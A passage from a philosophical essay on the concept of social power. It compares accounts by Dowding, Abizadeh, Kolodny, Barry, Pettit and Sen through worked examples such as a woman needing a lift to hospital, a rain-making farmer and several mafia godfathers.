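Morriss and Pansardi were to some extent answering different questions. Morriss was asking what an attribution of power means, and Pansardi was asking what social theorists are studying when they make one. A council reviewing its night transport has reason to follow Pansardi and look for the relations on which each resident's journey depends. But the claim about incentives is too strong for the bus, because the passenger changes nobody's incentives by boarding. Pansardi could reply that the bus company runs the route because of its passengers' fares, so passengers as a group do shape its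 incentives. That is true, but it gives each passenger only a minute share in a collective power over the company, whereas the woman's ability to get to the hospital is substantial and depends on how good the timetable is.

### Dowding's two powers

Keith Dowding kept both ideas and gave them separate names. As Lukes and Haglund set out his definitions, outcome power is an actor's ability to bring about outcomes or help bring them about. Social power is the ability to do so by deliberately changing the incentive structure of one or more other actors. Anyone with social power therefore has outcome power, but not everyone with outcome power has social power.

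The woman has outcome power if asking gets her to the hospital. The neighbour has it too, for the same arrival, because the definition includes helping. A judge therefore can't use the definition to decide how to divide the result between them, though this isn't a fault in the definition.

Whether she also has social power depends on whether asking changes the neighbour's incentives. An offer of petrol money does, and so does a threat. A plain request is less clear, but Dowding counts providing information among the means of social power, alongside threats, offers and commands. If she tells him that she thinks her appendix has burst, she changes what he can expect to happen if he stays on the sofa, and that seems to be enough. But if he has heard her groaning through the wall and is already looking for his keys, she has nothing to tell him. He still drives her, but on this occasion she has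 exercised no social power.

This result is reasonable if the question is whether she moved him, but it would be a strange reason for the nurse to change her mind about sending the woman home. Dowding thought that actors have social power because of the resources they bring to a bargain, and he concluded that it "always depends upon a coalition of mutual or allied interests". So willing partners are a normal part of social power, even on a definition that concerns changing what other people have reason to do.

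### Partners, resisters and people affected

In *The Grammar of Social Power*, Abizadeh argues that many theorists have equated social power with power-over because, since Weber, they have conflated power-over with power despite resistance. The hospital case shows the difference. The woman who gets a willing neighbour to leave his sofa has power over him in Dahl's sense, though he doesn't resist. If his wife hides the car keys and the woman rings for a taxi, she reaches the hospital despite the wife's resistance, but without getting the wife to do anything.

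He draws on Hannah Arendt, whose work on power stressed people acting together, to add that other people can assist as well as resist. Power is social when it consists in a relation between agents within a social structure. His formula for social power therefore includes the person with the capacity (v), the outcomes (O), those who assist (X) and those who resist (Y), all within a given structural context (c).

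In the hospital case, the neighbour belongs to X, and his wife belongs to Y once she hides the keys. The context c is easy to overlook because it usually stays the same. It includes the facts that private citizens may own cars and that people in this town answer the door at night. Suppose the town had a strict custom against women calling on married men after dark. The neighbour might be just as fond of the woman at his door, and his car just as reliable, but he would pretend not to hear her knock. She would have lost the power even though neither her character nor his had changed.

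Abizadeh distinguishes three ways of exercising power with others: joint intentional action, strategic coordination and non-strategic coordination. The trip to the hospital can probably illustrate all three. If the woman and the neighbour set out together to get her there, with her giving directions while he drives, they are acting jointly. If she waits at the corner because she expects him to pass at ten, and he slows down because he expects her to be there, they are coordinating strategically, because each acts on an expectation about what the other will do. The bus passenger and the driver coordinate non-strategically, because he follows the timetable and she reads it without either needing to think about the other.

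He also denies that power-with and power-over exclude each other, since each can be the basis of the other. A foreman can use his power to give orders to get his crew's help in finishing a roof, and the crew can stick together to make him pay overtime. The neighbour and his son might likewise combine to make the wife give up the keys, and the woman would then owe her trip to power-over that she had no part in.

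Kolodny objects that the formula makes all agential power social. This could happen because Abizadeh lets X and Y be empty. A woman who mends her own fence, alone and unopposed, has a capacity to effect an outcome with the assistance of no one and despite the resistance of no one. Abizadeh might answer that the context makes her power social, since even a solitary job takes place among people who could interfere and don't. But if that is enough, "social" rules out hardly anything people do unless they are isolated from everyone else.

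Kolodny keeps the partners in the definition but replaces the people whose resistance must be overcome with "patients", meaning people to whom something happens. On his revision, v has social power with respect to O if v can bring O about with the help of X and, in doing so, affects patients Y. If the mended fence blocks the light to next door's kitchen, the woman has exercised social power over the matter, even without a partner or an opponent. She has not exercised it if the fence stands alone on a moor, where it is hard to find a patient.

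In the hospital case, the neighbour is the partner. The patients, meaning the people affected, might include his wife, who spends the evening alone, and a man in the waiting room who is moved one place down the queue. If a partner can also be a patient, the neighbour is one too, since he misses the end of the film. But suppose he works nights at the hospital and was about to drive there with an empty passenger seat. With his assistance she can still get to the hospital, and the trip affects almost nobody else. Kolodny's formula may then give her little or no social power, depending on whether carrying a passenger counts as an effect on the driver.

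The dispute is therefore about which capacities should be called "social". Both formulas start with a capacity to effect O, which may depend on somebody else's assistance, and neither requires power over the assistant. Abizadeh's version is more useful to the nurse because it includes the wife and the car keys, which could stop the trip. On Kolodny's version, the nurse would have to consider the keys when deciding whether the woman had the capacity at all. The council may prefer Kolodny's because it draws attention to the people affected by everyone else's lifts.

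### What rulers depend on

A sceptic may still feel that a lift given freely is too much the neighbour's doing to count as a power of hers. One reply is that even rulers, whose power nobody doubts, depend on the cooperation of others. In the sixteenth century, Étienne de La Boétie argued in his *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude* that a tyrant has only the power his subjects give him, and would fall if they simply stopped serving him. David Hume argued in his essay *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741) that the governed always have force on their side because they outnumber their governors, so rulers have only opinion to support them. Hume thought that even a sultan who could drive his subjects like cattle had to persuade his own guards.

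The same is true on a smaller scale. The philosopher Thomas Wartenberg used the term "peripheral agents" for the people in the background whose behaviour sustains one person's power over another. Dahl's hold over Jones is a good example, although Dahl didn't discuss it in these terms. His threat to fail Jones works because a registrar will record the mark and because employers or other universities will later care about it. If they all stopped paying attention to marks, he could go on failing Jones every term without getting him to read anything. Abizadeh gives the case of a mafia boss who can order his henchmen about because they, the other gangs and the police all recognise him as the boss, and because everyone knows that the others do. (He also thinks that such a boss can get results without giving any orders, which is a separate matter.)

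Rulers, teachers and gangsters have power over others even though that power depends on other people's compliance, so such dependence can't disqualify a power. This is especially awkward for a sceptic who counts only power-over as real power, because power-over most obviously depends on compliance.

The sceptic can reply that the ruler can compel his helpers and the woman can't compel hers. A ruler's helpers can all obey out of fear, because they can fear one another. Suppose that three guards all hate the king, and each obeys because he expects the other two to arrest him if he doesn't. All three comply out of fear, even if the king is too weak to lift a sword. This defeats one common answer to the sceptic, which is that the ruler frightens the cook through a guard and the guard through a captain, so someone at the end of the line must be unafraid. La Boétie's advice to stop serving is correct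 for the three guards acting together, but it could be fatal for whichever of them follows it first.

So the rulers' case shows that a power can depend wholly on compliance, but not that it can depend on *free* compliance, which is what the woman's case requires. Suppose one of the king's three guards comes to love him and would now obey without the threat of arrest. The king can still collect taxes and close the port, and he is if anything a little safer. If the other two guards come to love him as well, nobody obeys from fear, yet at no stage has he lost the power to close the port. He may have less power over his guards in Weber's sense, because he could no longer rely on their fear if their love failed. This changes what supports his power to get things done, but he still has that power. If a king can have the power to close a port through willing guards, it is difficult to see why the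 woman can't have the power to get to the hospital through a willing neighbour.

The cases still differ in how easily the helpers can withdraw. The neighbour can end the woman's power on his own by going to bed. A single guard or factory hand usually can't end anyone's power, because somebody else will take his place. Zheng (2022), in *Reconceptualizing solidarity as power from below*, describes solidarity as the collective ability of otherwise powerless people to organise for transformative social change. She quotes the union song "Solidarity Forever", in which the workers point out that without their brain and muscle "not a single wheel can turn". An owner's dependence on a thousand workers underlies both his power over each of them while they act separately and the power they may have over him when they organise.

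Having many helpers protects the ruler only if they fail him independently. The same is true of the woman who needs a lift. If each of two neighbours is available on 90 nights in 100, and one man's absence has nothing to do with the other's, she can get a lift on 99 nights in 100. If they play for the same darts team and are away on the same nights, she can get one on only about 90. Guards who watch one another are like the men on the darts team, because their failures are linked. Each obeys because the rest do, so when a few stop, the others lose their reason to obey. A government that looked solid may then fall within months, though nobody concludes from this that it had no power before.

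The argument from rulers removes one reason for denying that the woman has a power, but it can't establish that she has one. Dahl imagined standing on a street corner and commanding all the drivers to keep to the right-hand side of the road. Every driver complies, as fully as a king's subjects could, but most people would think him mad if he took this as a sign of his power over them. The bus passenger resembles him in that her driver would also have done the same thing without her. But whether she reaches the hospital depends on whether she gets on the bus, while the traffic keeps to the right whether or not Dahl commands it.

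## Telling power from luck and favour

Dahl got what he commanded on the street corner, but he would have got it even if he had kept quiet. In Brian Barry's terms, he was lucky. *Is it Better to be Powerful or Lucky?*, Barry's article, quoted by Lukes and Haglund, defines luck as "the probability of getting what you want without trying" and decisiveness as the amount by which trying raises that probability. Success is the sum of the two, the probability of getting what you want if you do try.

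Suppose the woman's neighbour drives her to the hospital with probability 0.9 if she asks. On some nights he sees her light on at an odd hour and comes round, so she would get there with probability 0.2 even if she didn't ask. Her success is 0.9, her luck is 0.2, and her decisiveness is the difference, 0.7.

Barry used the same subtraction as Dahl's M, but applied it to what the person gets rather than to what the helper does, so his version is the better guide to whether she can get to the hospital. Her decisiveness is zero when the bridge is down, however readily the neighbour starts his car. The bus passenger's decisiveness is close to 1, although she has no effect on her driver.

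High decisiveness isn't always an advantage, though. If the neighbour became more watchful and came unasked on 60 nights in 100, the patient's luck would rise to 0.6 and her decisiveness would fall to 0.3. Her success would still be 0.9, and she would have some protection on nights when she was too ill to ask. A nurse who thought her patient might faint would welcome the change, because an unconscious patient can't ask for help and must rely on luck.

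For Barry, a more powerful actor can overcome more opposition, which means staying decisive across a wider range of unfavourable preferences. He didn't equate power with being decisive on a particular occasion, which depends on what everybody else happens to want. In Lukes and Haglund's example, if Mexico's interests coincide with those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do, that makes Mexico luckier than Costa Rica, but not more powerful.

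### Varying what the helper wants

Dowding uses the same idea to define a person's power as their probability of getting what they want if they act, taken over all possible worlds that differ from the actual one only in other people's preferences. Luck and decisiveness change whenever the neighbour's feelings change, but power doesn't, because its definition already covers the worlds in which the neighbour feels differently.

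The neighbour complies with probability 0.9 when he is friendly towards the woman and never when he is unfriendly. A hired driver, by contrast, complies with probability 0.9 when he likes her and 0.8 when he doesn't, because he wants the fare either way.

| Helper | Friendly | Unfriendly | Average, equal weights | Average, friendly 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.855 |
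| Hired driver | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.895 |

As long as both men are friendly, nobody could tell them apart by counting arrivals. With equal weights, she has nearly twice as much power with the driver as with the neighbour. If both men are friendly 95 per cent of the time, the difference in her power shrinks to 0.04.

Dowding's definition doesn't specify the weights, and any choice of them causes a problem. If the judge weights each world by how likely it is, the woman's power falls whenever the neighbour becomes more likely to turn against her, although Dowding wanted power to stay constant as preferences vary. Equal weights avoid this, but then the result depends on how finely the judge divides the worlds. Splitting "unfriendly" into "indifferent" and "hostile", with the same figures for each, lowers the neighbour's average to 0.30 and the driver's to about 0.83, even though nothing about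 either man has changed.

The nurse should use the likely weights, because she wants to know about the next few weeks. Someone drafting a rule that has to work after people fall out might prefer not to average. Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, take roughly this approach to protecting people from interference. They want the protection to be as strong as possible in each scenario, "regardless of the probability of that scenario itself". Applied to lifts, this means comparing the neighbour's 0 with the driver's 0.8, however rarely the neighbour is unfriendly.

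The judge must also decide which preferences to vary. The driver's 0.8 assumes that he dislikes the woman but still likes money. If he didn't care about money either, he would stay at home, and thirty pounds would be no more use to her than the neighbour's lost affection. Dowding's wording covers every preference of every other person, which would leave hardly anyone with much power, since police officers and bank clerks have preferences too. In practice, a judge has to vary only the preferences that might really change.

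Another difficulty is that the definition averages success, which includes luck. Suppose that drivers prefer the right-hand side of the road in half the worlds and the left in the other half. Dahl, commanding them to keep right, gets his way in half the worlds and so scores 0.5, though his commands never make a difference. Subtracting, in each world, the chance that he would have got his way without acting reduces his score to zero. In the woman's case, the same correction lowers the neighbour's equal-weight average from 0.45 to 0.35, because he sometimes comes unasked when he is friendly. The driver's average stays at 0.85 if he never comes without a booking.

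### Systematic luck

Luck in Barry's sense needn't be random. Dowding pointed out that some groups get what they want year after year without having to act, because of how society is structured, and he called this systematic luck. In an interview with Zan Boag for *New Philosopher*, he compared someone who wins $1,000 at odds of ten million to one with someone who wins $1 million at a thousand to one. He thought most people would call the bigger winner luckier, though that win was far more probable. He concluded that luck depends not only on chance but also on how far someone does better than expected. That idea is looser than Barry's probability, and it may explain some of the trouble the term has caused.

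Capitalists are Dowding's main example. Drawing on the political scientist Adam Przeworski, he argued that elections and politicians' short time horizons stop any government from moving to a socialist economy, so capitalists keep their position without having to defend it. He allowed that they may also be powerful, and that politicians may hold back partly for fear that business would intervene. But he thought there was an empirical difference, because capitalists who are only lucky, unlike powerful ones, won't be able to respond when somebody challenges their interests.

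Suppose the town council starts a night bus that passes the large houses on the hill because the depot is at the top. The residents there have never written to the council, yet they can now get to the hospital at any hour, while people on the estate across the river still can't. To find out whether the hill residents have power over the route or were just lucky, someone judging the outcome could ask what would happen if the council proposed to move the depot. If the residents could block the move, they already had power over the route but hadn't needed to use it.

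Dowding insisted on the difference to guard against the "blame fallacy", the assumption that if some people are powerless, powerful people must be stopping them. The estate may have no bus because its residents never organised. Each would have had to give up several evenings for a service that would run whether or not they had helped to win it, so each left the work to the others. Economists call this a collective action problem, and it can stop a group from getting what it wants even when nobody opposes it.

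### Whether the label hides power

Lukes and Haglund accept that nobody should infer power from benefit alone, but they object to Dowding's alternative. They argue that governments depend on a healthy economy for re-election, and the economy depends on what investors do, so capitalists constrain politicians just by carrying on their business. The lack of any visible intervention therefore doesn't show that capitalists lack power. Barry, whose concept of luck Dowding had adopted, also disputed Dowding's argument about capitalists. Dowding replied to him in *Resources, power and systematic luck* (2003).

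They also object that luck explains nothing. A single lottery win may be luck, but when outcomes repeatedly match one group's interests, something must be sustaining the pattern. They compare income distribution and welfare provision in Scandinavia with those elsewhere, and conclude that how much power capitalists have is partly a political choice. They also argue that powerful people can create or worsen a collective action problem. For example, American workers who find it hard to form a union face employers who can sack organisers at little legal risk. Similarly, if the council had held its only consultation about the night bus at two o'clock on a weekday afternoon, the estate's failure to organise would seem less due to the estate itself.

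Dowding can fairly answer that he used "luck" to describe a probability, not to explain it. He explained the high probability by the structure of resources and preferences. He can add that his test already detects much of the power his critics have in mind. If a government raised taxes on capital and investors moved their money abroad, the investors would have responded to the challenge, whether or not they meant to punish anyone.

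History is harder for him to deal with. Lukes and Haglund cite John Gaventa's study of an Appalachian valley where miners who had once fought the mine owners eventually stopped resisting them. The owners' victories had changed what the miners thought was worth wanting. An observer who arrived after that would have seen the owners getting their way without trying.

Like any test that varies the helpers' preferences, Dowding's test underrates people who control those preferences. Take a landlord whose tenants drive him wherever he likes without being asked, and who years ago evicted a tenant who refused. If he still owns the houses, the test works well, because the tenants would fear eviction and drive him even if they resented him. If he has sold the houses and they drive him out of habit, the test gives him little power, which also seems right, because he could do nothing if they stopped.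 But he may have sold the houses and still run the local school and newspaper, through which he has taught the tenants that driving him is an honour. The test then gives him less power because they wouldn't drive him if they resented him, even though he is the one who prevents that resentment.

So the disagreement over capitalists is partly about facts, such as how investors would respond to a challenge, and partly about what the word "luck" leads people to expect. Someone who reads that the hill is lucky to have a bus is unlikely to ask who chose the site of the depot. A judge can keep Barry's arithmetic and avoid this by saying what holds the luck in place. (Abizadeh goes further and denies that getting one's way without acting is a mere matter of luck, an argument that belongs with outcomes that come without an order.)

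### Favour and freedom

On Barry's measure, most of the woman's success comes from her own efforts, because asking raises her chance from 0.2 to 0.9. But the neighbour drives her only because he likes her, so her success can owe little to luck and still depend entirely on his favour.

Philip Pettit thinks this kind of dependence is incompatible with freedom. He belongs to the republican tradition in philosophy, which goes back to ancient Rome and contrasts the free person with the slave. A slave whose kindly master lets him do as he pleases is still a slave, because he acts with the master's permission. In *Capability and Freedom*, Pettit (2001) applies this view to the economist Amartya Sen's idea of a capability, a person's real freedom to do or be various things. Both writers allow other people to do the work, provided the person's preference determines the result.

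If freedom were only a matter of getting what one wants, a prisoner could become free by learning to want to stay in his cell. That is absurd, so a free person must be able to get either option, whichever she prefers. Pettit then makes a parallel argument about favour, using the example of someone whose masters constantly interfere with her because she won't flatter them. If an option that depends on their favour were enough for freedom, she could free herself by learning to enjoy flattering them. That seems just as absurd to him, so a free person's preferences must prevail whether or not powerful people are fond of her.

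He adds the case of an oil-rich potentate who, perhaps on a whim, spends his income on his poor subjects. They have plenty of food, excellent teachers and subsidised helicopters, and the seriously ill fly to the best hospitals abroad. They may decline any of this. Their prospects are excellent, but Pettit denies that they have the corresponding capabilities, because one man could end all of this whenever he likes. In a variation, they can improve their prospects further by fawning on his family and favourites.

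The potentate's patients reach hospital more reliably than the woman does, and they too rely on somebody's goodwill. Even if the argument shows that she isn't free to get to the hospital at night, she may still have the power to get there. Learning to be agreeable is a poor way to become free, but it can be a good way to get to the hospital, just as learning to drive is, and Hobbes counted eloquence among a man's powers. Pettit himself still calls it a power when he describes how the subjects hold it: they "have that power only by the grace and favour of someone" who need not continue that favour.

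In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), Sen replied with three versions of a case in which a disabled woman can't leave her house without help. In the first, nobody helps her. In the second, helpers always come, either through a social security system or because volunteers are kind. In the third, she has well-paid servants who must obey her. Sen agrees that the servants give her a freedom that the volunteers don't. But he objects that the republican view treats the woman with volunteers as unfree, just like the woman with no help, even though the woman with volunteers can leave her house.

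Sen's middle case includes both volunteers and helpers whom the law obliges to come. A legally obliged helper is closer to a servant than to a volunteer, so a republican can say that social security makes people freer. Qizilbash's *Some Reflections on Capability and Republican Freedom* notes that Pettit himself wants citizens to have social and medical security, and it sets out the middle case with volunteers alone. Sen's point still holds in that version. A willing neighbour raises a stranded woman's chance of reaching the hospital from zero to 0.9, and any account of what she can do has to include that change. But a woman who has to keep her volunteers happy may be able to go out and still be unable to keep her self-respect. Qizilbash suggests that the capability approach can also recognise this loss, if it counts self-respect among the things people should be able to achieve.

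### Depending on everybody

If depending on other people's goodwill makes someone unfree, perhaps nobody is free. *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson, 2017) develops this objection through an example of three masters and a slave. No master can overpower the slave alone, but any two of them could together. All three are benevolent, so the slave does as he likes. Republicans hold that one master's benevolence doesn't make a slave free, and it is hard to see why the benevolence of three would. But everyone in society, including kings and generals, could be overpowered by others who joined forces.

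In Simpson's more realistic case, a Dalit (a member of the group that the Indian caste system treated as untouchable) draws water from a village well. He is strong and carries a knife, so he could fend off one attacker but not several. Suppose every villager has sincerely given up caste prejudice, and he fills his bucket without thinking of danger. Only the villagers' beliefs have changed, which is not enough to make him free by Pettit's standard, but most people would surely say that he is now free.

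Lovett and Pettit answer that people who might form a gang don't yet have a gang's abilities. In their example, a woman jogs through a park every evening, and any two local residents could attack her if they acted together. But each would have to know that the other wanted to, and they would need a plan, such as a time and place to meet. Strangers normally have neither, and asking around for a partner is risky. By contrast, the white customers in a café in the early twentieth-century American South dominate a black customer even if nobody says a word, because they all know that if one of them orders him out, the others will back him up.

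This is convincing about the park, but less so about the three masters, who could quickly reach an agreement. Lovett and Pettit concede that the slave may have good reason to fear them, but say he isn't yet dominated because he fears their acquiring an ability they don't yet have. This distinction may save the definition, but it would hardly reduce the slave's reason to fear the masters.

Unlike the jogger, who only needs people to leave her alone, the woman needs someone to act. Her neighbour can strand her without an accomplice by staying at home, so the reply to Simpson doesn't help her while she has no one else to turn to. It would help her in a town with a dozen independent taxi drivers, who could strand her only if they all refused. That would normally take an agreement of the kind that the strangers in the park lack. But if every driver avoids her estate after dark, no agreement is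 necessary, and she is as badly off as the customer in the café. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, prefers the old word "independency" to "independence" because the latter suggests self-sufficiency. The woman with a dozen taxis isn't self-sufficient, but no single driver can keep her at home by refusing.

It also matters what the neighbour could do with his position. Pettit defines interference as removing, replacing or misrepresenting one of a person's options, or threatening to do so. A neighbour who is too tired to drive has probably not interfered with anybody. But if he lets the woman know that the lifts will stop if she objects to his extension, he has interfered with her choice to object, and he can do so only because she has nobody else to ask. Pettit's test for adequate protection is whether people can look one another in the eye without good reason to be fearful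 or deferential because of such a power to interfere. A judge who wants to know how far the woman depends on favour could ask whether she would dare to object to the extension.

The protection needn't be absolute, and it needn't always come from the law. Pettit allows that social norms, or the prospect of being slighted or ostracised, may be enough to restrain the more powerful party. If the neighbours would shun a man for leaving a sick neighbour stranded, even one who couldn't stand the woman would probably drive her. On the nights when he disliked her, she would then have something much closer to the hired driver's 0.8, without having to pay him.

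## Judging outcomes that come without an order

A man who would lose his neighbours' respect for leaving a sick woman stranded may help her before she asks. He sees her light on at an odd hour, finds her doubled up in the hall and drives her to the hospital. She wanted to go, but she didn't order or ask him to take her. Brian Barry and Keith Dowding would call her lucky because she benefited passively from what someone else did. Dowding tests for power by varying what the helper wants. Another test is to vary what the woman wants and see whether the outcome would change too.

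### Liberty without control

Amartya Sen had already argued in *Liberty as Control* (1982) that a person may have effective liberty when others choose as she would have chosen, even though she controls nothing herself.

The question came out of the liberal paradox, a theorem Sen proved in 1970 about rules for turning individual preferences into a ranking for society as a whole. No such rule can work for every set of preferences, respect unanimous preferences, and make at least two people decisive over something in their own personal sphere. As Pettit recounts, this raised the question of what "decisive" means. On a narrow reading, a person is decisive between A and B only if she can choose between them. On a broader reading, it is enough that what she would have chosen determines the outcome.

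The theorem holds on both readings, but Sen defended the broader one. In a 1983 paper, he described an unconscious patient whose doctors know she would refuse a certain treatment. They withhold it, although they think this makes her less likely to recover. She exercises no control, but Sen thought the doctors served her liberty well. He took the same view of police who prevent street crime, since most people would choose not to be mugged.

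The philosopher G. A. Cohen complained that in some of Sen's cases people merely happen to get what they want. Pettit doesn't defend Sen on every case, but he explains that the complaint wouldn't apply if people got what they prefer *because* they prefer it. The doctors meet this condition if they would have treated a patient who wanted treatment. The police meet it if citizens generally share the wish to be safe and would force the police to change if they stopped acting on that wish.

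Pettit calls this looser form of control virtual control. A person has it over an arrangement if she leaves the arrangement alone only because it gives her what she wants, and would revise it if it stopped doing so. Suppose the woman's sister once asked the neighbour to look in every evening, and the woman lets this continue because it suits her. She would end the arrangement if he started turning up drunk, so she has virtual control over it even though she doesn't run it. Pettit's later chapter *Freedom in the Spirit of Sen* keeps the distinction between active and virtual control separate from Sen's distinction, so a person can have either kind of control whether she chooses for herself or others choose as she would.

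### Abizadeh's three tests

Sen and Pettit were writing about freedom, and Abizadeh develops a similar idea for power. His basic test, which he calls the welcome test, has two versions:

- After the event, did the person favour the outcome?
- Before the event, if she favoured the outcome, would it obtain?

The almsgiver who was robbed of his wallet fails the first version. He passes the second because he has the power to get himself mugged wherever there are muggers, and an undercover police officer might use that power to make an arrest. The second version also allows for power that its holder hates having. John Stuart Mill deplored the power that Victorian law gave him over his wife, but he still had it because he could have got his way if he had wanted to.

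Agential power, Abizadeh's term for power that someone exercises by acting, must pass two further tests. The intentional action test requires that the outcome come about through something the person does on purpose. The linkage test requires that her favouring the outcome help explain the intention with which she acts.

Suppose the woman is furious with the pain and slams her front door. The noise brings the neighbour out, and he drives her to the hospital. She favoured getting there, and something she did on purpose led to it. But wanting to go to the hospital doesn't explain why she slammed the door, so she fails the linkage test. She would have passed if she had slammed it to get his attention.

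The link doesn't require her to intend the outcome. Abizadeh describes a film mogul who uses his power over actresses' careers to coerce them into sex. Fear of him spreads, and people on set begin to defer to his artistic judgement. He liked this deference, though he hadn't coerced anyone to get it. Abizadeh supposes that he liked it because of a more general preference for subordinating women, which also led to the coercion, and concludes that the mogul effected the deference. The mogul's crimes also caused his imprisonment, but he didn't effect it, because he never favoured it.

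A tyrant who cares only about carrying out his religious adviser's directives is a harder case. His subjects' welfare depends entirely on what he does, but he is indifferent to it, so he doesn't favour any particular effect on them. Abizadeh replies that the tyrant favours his own actions and wants them to be effective, and thereby favours the whole package of their consequences. It would certainly be odd to say that he had no power over his subjects. But Abizadeh's reply makes "welcome" a weak condition, since people can welcome a package while regretting much of what is in it.

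### Standing ready

Acting on purpose can include holding back. In one of Abizadeh's cases, a farmer has a machine that can make rain but can't prevent it. She needs rain today and intends to switch the machine on if necessary. It rains naturally, so she leaves the machine off. Abizadeh holds that she effected the rain without causing it, because she had made sure there would be rain whether or not it fell naturally.

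The obvious objection is that the farmer did nothing. Abizadeh compares her to an assassin who plans to shoot only if a rival hasn't killed the victim by three in the morning. When the rival succeeds, the assassin deliberately holds his fire, as planned. Neither he nor the farmer could ensure that they would bring about the result themselves, but that would be a failure only if they wanted to.

The woman could stand ready in the same way. Suppose she decides to ring for a taxi if the neighbour hasn't looked in by nine, and he comes at half past eight. On Barry's arithmetic her arrival counts as luck, because she would have arrived without trying, but on Abizadeh's view she made sure of it. A woman who only hoped the neighbour would come would have reached the hospital just as quickly that evening, but would have been stranded if he had been out.

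### Getting one's way without acting

Abizadeh calls the power to obtain outcomes other than through one's intentional actions "elicitory power." His main example is a mafia godfather whose henchmen know his aims well enough to anticipate his wishes. When a police officer is building a case against the godfather, the henchmen kill the officer without telling the godfather about the threat. He would have wanted the killing had he known, and they would have tried to bring about whatever else he wanted. The killing passes both versions of the welcome test but fails the intentional action test, because he did nothing.

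The henchmen could have several reasons for serving the godfather. If he is vengeful, they may serve him because they expect him to kill them for disloyalty or incompetence. The political scientist Carl Friedrich used the term "rule of anticipated reactions" for the way people adjust what they do to the reaction they expect from someone powerful, who then has no need to react.

A figurehead godfather can't punish anybody, and his henchmen know it. But if he fell, rival gangs would bring them down too, and they need some way to avoid working against each other. So they coordinate by doing what they think he wants, whether or not they respect his judgement.

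An old godfather has no rivals left and can't get out of bed. His henchmen have served him so long that they can't imagine doing anything else. They would do anything he wished except take revenge on one another.

The old godfather resembles the landlord whose former tenants still drive him around out of habit. The landlord has little power by Dowding's test, but the godfather has a lot by Abizadeh's, because his henchmen would serve him whatever he wanted. These results are compatible because Abizadeh holds the helpers' feelings fixed. Someone who needs the officer left alone this week should therefore try to change the godfather's mind, but predicting whether the gang will still obey him in five years requires knowing how the henchmen feel.

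### Whether this is only stored-up power to act

A critic may say that the vengeful godfather's power is ordinary power to act, kept in reserve. In Dowding's version of this objection, the henchmen fear the godfather because of the reputation he earned through past acts. Abizadeh replies that having exercised power years ago isn't the same as exercising it now. And not everyone with a fearsome reputation had to earn it. For example, the owner of a giant corporation would move it abroad if the government raised corporate taxes, and the move would be catastrophic for the economy. The government keeps taxes low because it knows how capitalists in his position behave, even if he has never moved anything.

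The critic could instead say the godfather has a standing intention to punish failure, which would put him in the same position as the farmer with her machine. Abizadeh concedes the point for any godfather who has such an intention. But another godfather may never have thought about what he would do if his henchmen betrayed him. He is disposed to kill them, and they know it, though he hasn't decided to.

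A third proposal is to widen agential power to cover what people get because of things they *would* do. Abizadeh answers that the godfather would get the same service if he were harmless, as long as his henchmen believed he would take revenge. He adds that the proposal leaves out the figurehead and the old godfather, who couldn't take revenge on anyone. It also leaves out a charismatic prophet whose admirers fulfil her wishes before she is aware of them, simply because they enjoy serving her.

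The critic can reply that the harmless godfather's power rests on a mistake and will last only until somebody tests it. That reply doesn't apply to the figurehead, because his henchmen know that he can't hurt them and still do what he wants.

Abizadeh also argues from imitation. He imagines a society in which people are quick to notice and satisfy the wishes of anyone with light skin. A darker-skinned man buys lightening cream so that people will satisfy his wishes too, and it works. He has clearly exercised power. He spent money and effort to imitate an advantage that light-skinned people have without doing anything, which suggests that they have power too.

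Imitation can't establish this by itself. A farmer who pays for irrigation exercises power to get what a luckier farmer gets from the rain, but nobody concludes that the luckier farmer has power over the weather. People in the imagined society respond to what light-skinned people want, whereas rain falls regardless of what the luckier farmer wants. The argument therefore depends on whether outcomes vary with the person's wants.

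### Where benefit stops short of power

If a neighbour happens to splash water on someone's parched garden, the owner benefits, but this is no evidence of her power. It would be evidence if the neighbour had noticed that the owner wanted the plants watered and hoped to win her favour. It would also be evidence if the neighbour would have kept the water away had the owner preferred a dry garden, and if this were due to the owner's position in a social structure, such as the system of property. Abizadeh uses the term "structural power" for elicitory power that people have because of their social position.

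Abizadeh's most controversial case is a small capitalist who wants low taxes but can't move because of family responsibilities. Hundreds of other small capitalists in the area could leave, and the government keeps taxes low so that they won't. The immobile capitalist's preferences don't affect this decision. But if profits came to depend on a skilled workforce, which the state could train only by raising taxes, all the small capitalists, including him, would want higher taxes, and the government would raise them to keep the mobile ones. What he gets varies with what he wants, so Abizadeh credits him with power even though he does not cause the outcome.

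A clean water system that needs no maintenance during a resident's lifetime gives her the water she wants every day. But if she came to prefer kombucha, the system would still supply water. Abizadeh concludes that she benefits systematically without having any power.

This result depends on how the judge applies the test. If the resident favours clean water, she will get it, so the water supply seems to pass the welcome test before the event as well as after it. It fails only when the judge asks whether what she gets would change to match if she wanted something else. Abizadeh requires the outcome to vary in this way with what the person wants. The farmer with the machine meets this requirement because on dry days she gets rain only if she wants it, even though on wet days she gets it either way.

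| Case | Welcome after the event? | Would outcomes vary with the person's wants? | By way of an intentional action? | Linked to the intention? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer standing ready | Yes | Yes, on dry days | Yes, she holds back as planned | Yes | Agential power, without causing the rain |
| Vengeful godfather | Yes | Yes | No, unless he already intends to punish failure | Not needed | Elicitory power |
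| Figurehead godfather | Yes | Yes | No | Not needed | Elicitory power |
| Old godfather | Yes | Yes | No | Not needed | Elicitory power |
| Immobile small capitalist | Yes | Yes, if other capitalists' wants change too | No | Not needed | Elicitory power, without causing the tax rate |
| Resident with clean water | Yes | No | No | Not needed | Benefit without power |

The qualification in the small capitalist's row is a serious one. To work out what would happen if he wanted higher taxes, a judge has to suppose some reason for his wanting them. If the economy has changed, the other capitalists want them too and the government responds. If he has simply grown fond of the local school, nobody else's preferences have changed and taxes stay low. In that case he is no better off than the resident with a taste for kombucha. (If the whole town developed that taste, someone might well start to pipe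 it.)

Abizadeh's account of the concept's purposes also counts against this case. He thinks knowing who has elicitory power is useful because anyone who shapes those people's preferences can obtain outcomes through them. But a campaigner for higher taxes would gain nothing by changing this one man's mind. Abizadeh also suspects that resentment is out of place towards people whose power comes only from sharing preferences with others. The remaining purpose is evaluative. A critic of the tax system has good reason to record that people in the capitalist's position tend to get what they want, though it would be clearer to attribute the power to the capitalists as a group.

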